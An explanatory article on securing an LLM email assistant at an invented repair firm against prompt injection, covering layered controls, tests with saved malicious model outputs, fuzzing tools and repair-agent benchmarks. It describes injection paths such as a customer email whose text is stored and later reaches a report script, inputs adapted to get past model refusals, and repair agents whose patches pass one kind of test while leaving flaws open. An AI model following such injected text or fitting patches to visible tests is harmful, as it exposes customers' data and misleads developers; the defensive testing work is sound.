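| Did the manager's request call for this step? | The central interpreter, which runs a fixed program |
| Did a stranger supply the recipient's address? | The central interpreter, using source labels |
| May this recipient have the data? | The central policy, using the lists of readers |
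| Does the order include this supplier's parts? | The orders database |
| Could this text run as code? | The parser, template engine or web page that receives it |
| Did the request bypass the central check? | The database and firewall, which accept the assistant's requests only from the interpreter |

### Chains and layers

Some invented numbers help to compare the arrangements. Suppose the firm has five components, and each component's control has a 2% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one control fails is:

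1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%

Assuming failures are independent, an attacker who can reach five components, each with a control that fails 2% of the time, has a 9.6% chance of getting past at least one. A single central check with the same failure rate lowers that chance to 2% but exposes all five components when it fails, so both arrangements leave an average of 0.1 components exposed. If an attack has to get past the central check and then a local one, the chance that any component is exposed falls to 2% of 9.6%, or about 0.2%.

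That last figure depends on layers, meaning controls that an attack must defeat one after another. Take another invented example, in which the main model follows 10% of injections, a guard model misses 5% and a gateway's rules miss 20%. If the three are independent, the share of attacks that gets through is:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the main model and the guard are the same model, any injection the guard misses may also work on the main model. In that case, 1% of attacks get past all three layers, which is ten times the first estimate.

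A smaller overlap also does a lot of damage. Suppose 2% of injections exploit a blind spot that the two models share, and the models' other failures are independent. To keep the overall rates at 10% and 5%, the main model must follow about 8.2% of the remaining injections and the guard must miss about 3.1% of them. The share that gets past both models is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082 × 0.031 ≈ 0.022

The gateway's rules miss a fifth of these, so about 0.45% of attacks get through. This is more than four times the rate calculated by simple multiplication, because of a blind spot that covers one injection in 50.

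Yin cites a 2025 finding that a checking model adds almost nothing when it comes from the same family as the model it checks. Using different models can help. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked models that judge other models' answers. The attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against one small model and 19.3% of the time against a voting committee of seven different models. In tests on systems that combined instructions with several filters, the success rate fell from 90% to between 15% and 25%. Even at these lower rates, an attacker who can try several times would probably still succeed.

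A firm that wants independent layers should therefore combine different kinds of control, such as a model, a rule in ordinary code and a database permission, and check whether they rely on the same information. At the repair firm, the order lookup, the address-change operation and the approval screen all rely on the mail software to identify the sender. If that software accepts a forged address, all three treat the forger as the customer. The text message to the customer's phone doesn't rely on the mail software, so it can still stop a false change of address.

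## Testing the whole chain and repairing what fails

The text message to the customer's phone stops a false change of address only if the software waits for the customer's reply. An update could remove that wait, and the assistant would still work normally for honest customers. The repair firm therefore needs to run tests that attempt harmful actions every time the software changes.

### Component tests that assume a misled model

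Developers test a component by replacing the model with a small program that returns a saved response. They choose responses that a hijacked model might write, such as a lookup of another customer's order or a reply containing an image from an unknown site. The rest of the software is real, but it runs in a test environment with invented customers and a mail server that delivers nothing. They then check that the lookup, web page or database rejects each response.

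Ma and colleagues built their repair benchmark this way, with 429 security tests and 411 functional tests for the 116 flaws in LiLCVE. When an exploit depended on a model, they replayed fixed malicious outputs. They kept an attack variant only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the repaired one, and kept a functional test only if both versions passed it.

The firm can apply the same rule by switching off one control at a time in the test environment. If the lookup test still passes with the ownership check off, something else is blocking the request. The invented order number may have the wrong format, in which case the test has never reached the ownership check.

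A test should also check the effect at the sink, because an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. For an address change, the test compares the orders table before and after, and for an email, it checks what the mail server received. Each unsafe output should be paired with a harmless one, such as a lookup of the customer's own order, because a component that refuses everything would pass every security test.

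### Why live attacks are a poor test of a component

The result of a live attack depends on the model as well as the component. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian attribute the flaw in TicketOracle to the application's design, but say the chance of exploiting it depends largely on the model. A tester who used only Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 would have seen every attack fail, even though the application checked no addresses.

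Suppose the repair firm's lookup no longer checks who owns an order, and the model follows 2% of injected requests. There is an 82% chance that ten independent live attacks would all fail (0.98<sup>10</sup>), and the developers might conclude that the lookup was safe. A saved request for another customer's order, sent directly to the lookup, would expose the missing check on every run until someone repaired it.

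Most of the early attempts to test live agents in *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) would have looked like successful defences. The initial requests got agents to follow the intended sequence of tools only 27% of the time, but revising them using records of failed runs raised this to 95%. Straightforward test inputs triggered the unsafe effect 18.2% of the time, compared with 88.6% for inputs adapted to the model's safeguards.

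Fixed outputs can't cover everything a model might write, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Testing with them also doesn't measure how often a model would write something harmful, so the firm still needs live attacks for that. It should report the two results separately, because a more resistant model can lower the success rate of live attacks even if the firm has repaired nothing.

### From an email to a saved record

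Components can pass their own tests and still be unsafe together. ChainFuzzer examined 20 open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools. It confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the applications, and 302 of them required more than one tool. In the paper's opening example, an agent searches the web for a software fix, downloads it, saves it to a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they allow text written by a stranger to run as a program.

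The 302 flaws are good evidence that testing tools one at a time is not enough. They are weaker evidence of how common such flaws are elsewhere, because ChainFuzzer starts from dangerous operations and searches backwards for tools that could pass input to them.

At the repair firm, a complete test of the Friday report has to start with Monday's email. The developers send the email from a test customer's account, let the assistant process it, and then run the report on the same test database. Testing each conversation separately would miss an injection that is stored during the first and read during the second.

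They first run the path with saved model responses, so that any failure comes from the surrounding software. They then repeat it with the live model, which may produce output that the saved responses don't include, such as a tool call in a format the parser mishandles. After each run they check that the order notes contain only a link to the email, and that the email's text appears nowhere in the report's prompt, data file or web page.

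The developers put a made-up word in the email so that they can search for its text later. If the word turns up in the report's prompt, the email's text has leaked. The word's absence doesn't rule out a leak, because a model may have reworded the sentence that contained it. The developers therefore also use the request numbers in the logs and the provenance labels in the database to see which sources contributed to each record.

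The developers test that the old address remains after a missing confirmation, a reply from the wrong phone, a refusal by the reviewer, or a server crash during the update. If a second change arrives while the reviewer is reading the first, the second must be kept. They also test that a legitimate request changes exactly one order.

### Tools that search for dangerous paths

These tests cover only the paths that the developers have mapped, but automated tools can search for others. Psalm's *TaintedLlmPrompt*, a check for PHP programs, warns when user input can reach a model's prompt. In an assistant that answers customers' emails, this happens by design, so the warning helps developers list inputs but doesn't identify a flaw. Tracing where the model's output goes is harder.

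In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with a fuzzer, a program that automatically tries many inputs and monitors the results. Their tool, AgentFuzz, writes requests in ordinary language and revises those that come closest to a sink. It reports a flaw only when a test value reaches the sink.

In 20 open-source agents, AgentFuzz found 828 sinks and 34 previously unknown flaws. The researchers confirmed that all 34 flaws were exploitable. LLMSmith, the older tool that traces calls through source code, found only ten of them and raised 332 false alarms. To exploit 14 of the flaws, the researchers had to get past the model's refusals or the developer's written instructions. They observed that developers often used a prompt to forbid actions that ordinary code could have blocked.

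To look for missed flaws, the researchers inspected 83 sinks that AgentFuzz had not flagged and found one real flaw, in an agent that stored the attacker's text and used it in a later turn. AgentFuzz couldn't find this flaw because it tests only single prompts. The paper reports that AgentFuzz found 97% of flaws, but that figure counts only this one miss. If the remaining sinks had flaws at the same rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten, although with a sample this small the number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 50.

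*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads source code without running it, treats a model's output as untrusted, and follows that output to dangerous functions. A language model then helps discard paths that an outsider can't influence or that an adequate check protects.

TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws, but missed three of the seven that involved database queries. The comparison also includes AgentFuzz results for 12 of the 35. TaintP2X found ten of those and AgentFuzz found seven, and together they found all 12. The sample is small, but it supports using both kinds of tool, since tools like TaintP2X can examine code that is hard to run, while fuzzers like AgentFuzz can observe what the program does when it runs.

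The researchers then scanned 4,772 public code repositories and reported 101 paths in 75 projects. They sent 40 reports to maintainers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by publication. The unconfirmed reports may be false alarms or may not have been answered. The researchers also reviewed 114 candidates that passed the tool's filtering and found that 36 were false alarms. Some involved functions that only resembled calls to a model, and others had protections that took effect only when the program ran.

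TaintP2X works only on Python and can lose track of code that a program loads or generates while running. It also may not be able to identify which inputs influenced a model's reply, since this isn't always evident from the reply itself. Cheng (2026) offers a modest improvement by identifying prompt inputs whose content doesn't carry over into the reply. In files with such inputs, excluding them reduced the code to inspect by an average of 15%.

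General coding agents can now help with this work. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that Claude Code running the GLM-5.3 model succeeded on 84.5% of tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of reproducing real flaws. Finding an unknown flaw is harder than reproducing a known one, so this figure doesn't show what share of the firm's flaws such an agent would find. The firm should run the agent in a sandbox with no live passwords, because the code and documents it reads may contain text from strangers.

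### Repairs that leave the hole or break the product

Ma and colleagues tested five repair agents on the LiLCVE flaws, running each with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5. They counted a repair as successful only if the program still built and passed every security and functional test.

On average, the 20 combinations repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, compared with 36.6% of the ordinary flaws in AI software. The difference is 10.8 percentage points, or a relative drop of about 30%.

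The paper's introduction describes the 10.8-point gap as a comparison with conventional flaws, but the gap for conventional flaws in its results is 15.5 points. The larger figure is less reliable because it rests on published scores for seven of the 20 combinations, and six of those scores come from SWE-bench, which mostly tests ordinary bug fixes.

Agents may succeed less often on LLM-in-the-loop flaws partly because the repairs are larger. The developers' fixes changed a median of 43 lines for these flaws and 14 for ordinary ones. The gap in success rates also varied with the tools. OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, the most successful combination, repaired 54% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 56% of the ordinary ones. All four models are now behind the best available, so current agents may do better than the averages.

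Combining the published results for all 20 pairings shows which flaws were hardest to repair.

| LLM-in-the-loop flaw | Successful repairs | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | 135 | 400 | 34% |
| Generated queries | 16 | 132 | 12% |
| Tool actions | 12 | 116 | 10% |
| Rendering | 5 | 64 | 8% |
| Parsing | 33 | 60 | 55% |

Sixteen of the 20 combinations repaired nothing in at least one category, but some categories are so small that this could happen by chance. An agent with a 25.8% chance of repairing each flaw would still fail on all four rendering flaws about 30% of the time. The combined rates are less affected by chance, but they still come from repeated attempts at a few flaws.

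Ma and colleagues suggest that flaws in generated code are easier to repair than flaws in tool actions because the dangerous function is usually in one obvious place. To repair a tool action, the agent must work out which uses are legitimate and block the rest.

The paper also reports that 72.3% of the generated patches passed only the security tests or only the functional ones, but its detailed counts show that this is the share of failed patches, 339 out of 469. Of those 339, 219 kept the product working but left it open to attack, and 120 blocked the attacks but broke legitimate functionality. The agents also produced 201 successful patches, so about half of all 670 patches passed one kind of test and failed the other.

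A team that ran only its usual functional tests would have accepted the 201 good patches and 219 that left the vulnerability in place, so more than half of the repairs it installed would have failed. With only security tests, it would have accepted the same 201 good patches and 120 that broke the product.

In LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, a model-written query could make the database create files. The repair agent blocked queries containing certain words, but this repair failed because it also rejected harmless queries that used one of those words as a name. The human developers instead made the database engine itself reject the dangerous operation.

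The other case was ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface that displayed a model's output without making it safe. The repair agent added encoding to the usual message route, which stopped three versions of the attack, but some messages took another route and reached the page unencoded. The developers restored the protection at the final display step, which every message had to pass through.

When one of the repair firm's tests fails, the developers should first switch off the affected tool if it could cause serious harm. They should then fix the flaw at the sink and add the failed case to the permanent tests, along with several variations and a few similar but harmless requests. If an AI agent writes the fix, they should hide some of these tests from it so that it can't fit the patch to the exact examples.

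### A five-stage chain in a shopping assistant

Several modest weaknesses can add up to a serious one. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reports that Rein Security said in July it had found a chain of flaws in a major retailer's assistant that could let attackers bypass security controls. The account is Rein's own and the retailer is unnamed, so outsiders can't easily check it.

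The most dangerous path in the repair firm's first version was a similar chain, running from a customer's email through the order notes to the Friday report script. A reviewer who considered each weakness separately might have rated several as minor, such as copying customers' words into the notes. Blocking outbound connections would have stopped the theft of customers' details, but a hostile script could still have used the database password to alter orders.

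To test its layers, the firm can repeat the complete attack in the test environment with a different control switched off each time. If the attack succeeds when only the sandbox is off, no other control is stopping it. The firm can then add another control or accept that the sandbox needs much closer attention.

### Acceptance criteria for the repair firm

Before the new system goes live, the firm agrees on what the system must do to pass testing. The manager and developers choose the passing scores together, because a stricter limit on mistakes may mean more work for staff.

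| Test | Condition for acceptance | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed unsafe outputs | Every sink refuses every output, and each test detects when its control is off | Every night and before each release |
| Harmless requests | The system correctly completes at least 190 of 200 past requests, with personal details replaced | Before each release |
| Monday email to Friday report | No text from the email reaches the report's prompt, data or page | After any change to prompts, notes or reports |
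| Address change | Only the requested order changes, and only after every check | After any change to the procedure |
| One control off at a time | No single failure exposes the customer list or gives control of the server | Every three months |
| Live attacks | No harmful effect in 300 separate conversations | After a change of model or instructions |
| Investigation | Someone who didn't plant a false address traces it to its email within 30 minutes | Twice a year |
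| Recovery | Staff correct one false address without losing other changes, and replace all keys within an hour | Twice a year |

The tests with fixed outputs must have no failures, because an attack that works once in them will work every time. The live test can only put an upper limit on how often attacks succeed. If 300 independent conversations cause no harm, the success rate for attacks like those tested is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If even one attack causes harm, the developers need to find the control that failed instead of running more conversations to improve the average.

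The condition for harmless requests allows the system to pass up to ten of the 200 to staff or get them wrong. Someone should still read all ten, because making ten customers log in again is an inconvenience, while sending them somebody else's appointment details is a reason to reject the release.

### Signs of failure in operation

A system can change after it passes every test. Someone might grant an extra permission to solve an urgent problem, or the live server might end up with a different version of a library than the test server has. The firm should compare the versions, permissions and settings on the two servers each night and investigate any difference.

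As with the technicians' queries, a refusal by the database can mean that an earlier check has failed, even though the refusal prevented harm.

A sudden absence of refusals is also suspicious, because the check may have stopped running, though it may just be that nobody tried anything improper that week. To find out, the firm can send one known unsafe tool call a day through the live software, using two invented customers, and confirm that the refusal appears in the log. It should keep these calls out of its attack statistics.

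Staff may notice an overly strict repair before it triggers any security alarm. If the share of emails that the assistant passes to them doubles after a release, the new check may be rejecting legitimate requests. The developers should investigate quickly, because busy staff will bypass a control that gets in their way.

A developer may disable a failing test to release an unrelated change on time, then forget to restore it. The release record should therefore list every skipped test, who approved skipping it, and the date by which it must run again.

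### What NIST asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, for AI through "control overlays". NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with enhancements and supplementary guidance, tailored from a standard baseline.

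NIST's project page lists proposed overlays for assistants built on language models, for single agents and for multi-agent systems. The overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The single-agent overlay would suit the repair firm's email assistant, and the multi-agent one would apply if that assistant began passing tasks to others. Because the page describes these as proposed use cases, a buyer should ask any supplier who claims to follow them for the exact document and version.

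The existing catalogue already covers much of what the firm needs, including least privilege, input checks, audit records and security testing. Its control for repairing flaws requires an organisation to test updates for effectiveness and side effects before installing them. For the repair firm, that means running the fixed unsafe outputs and the 200 harmless requests on every security patch, including urgent ones.
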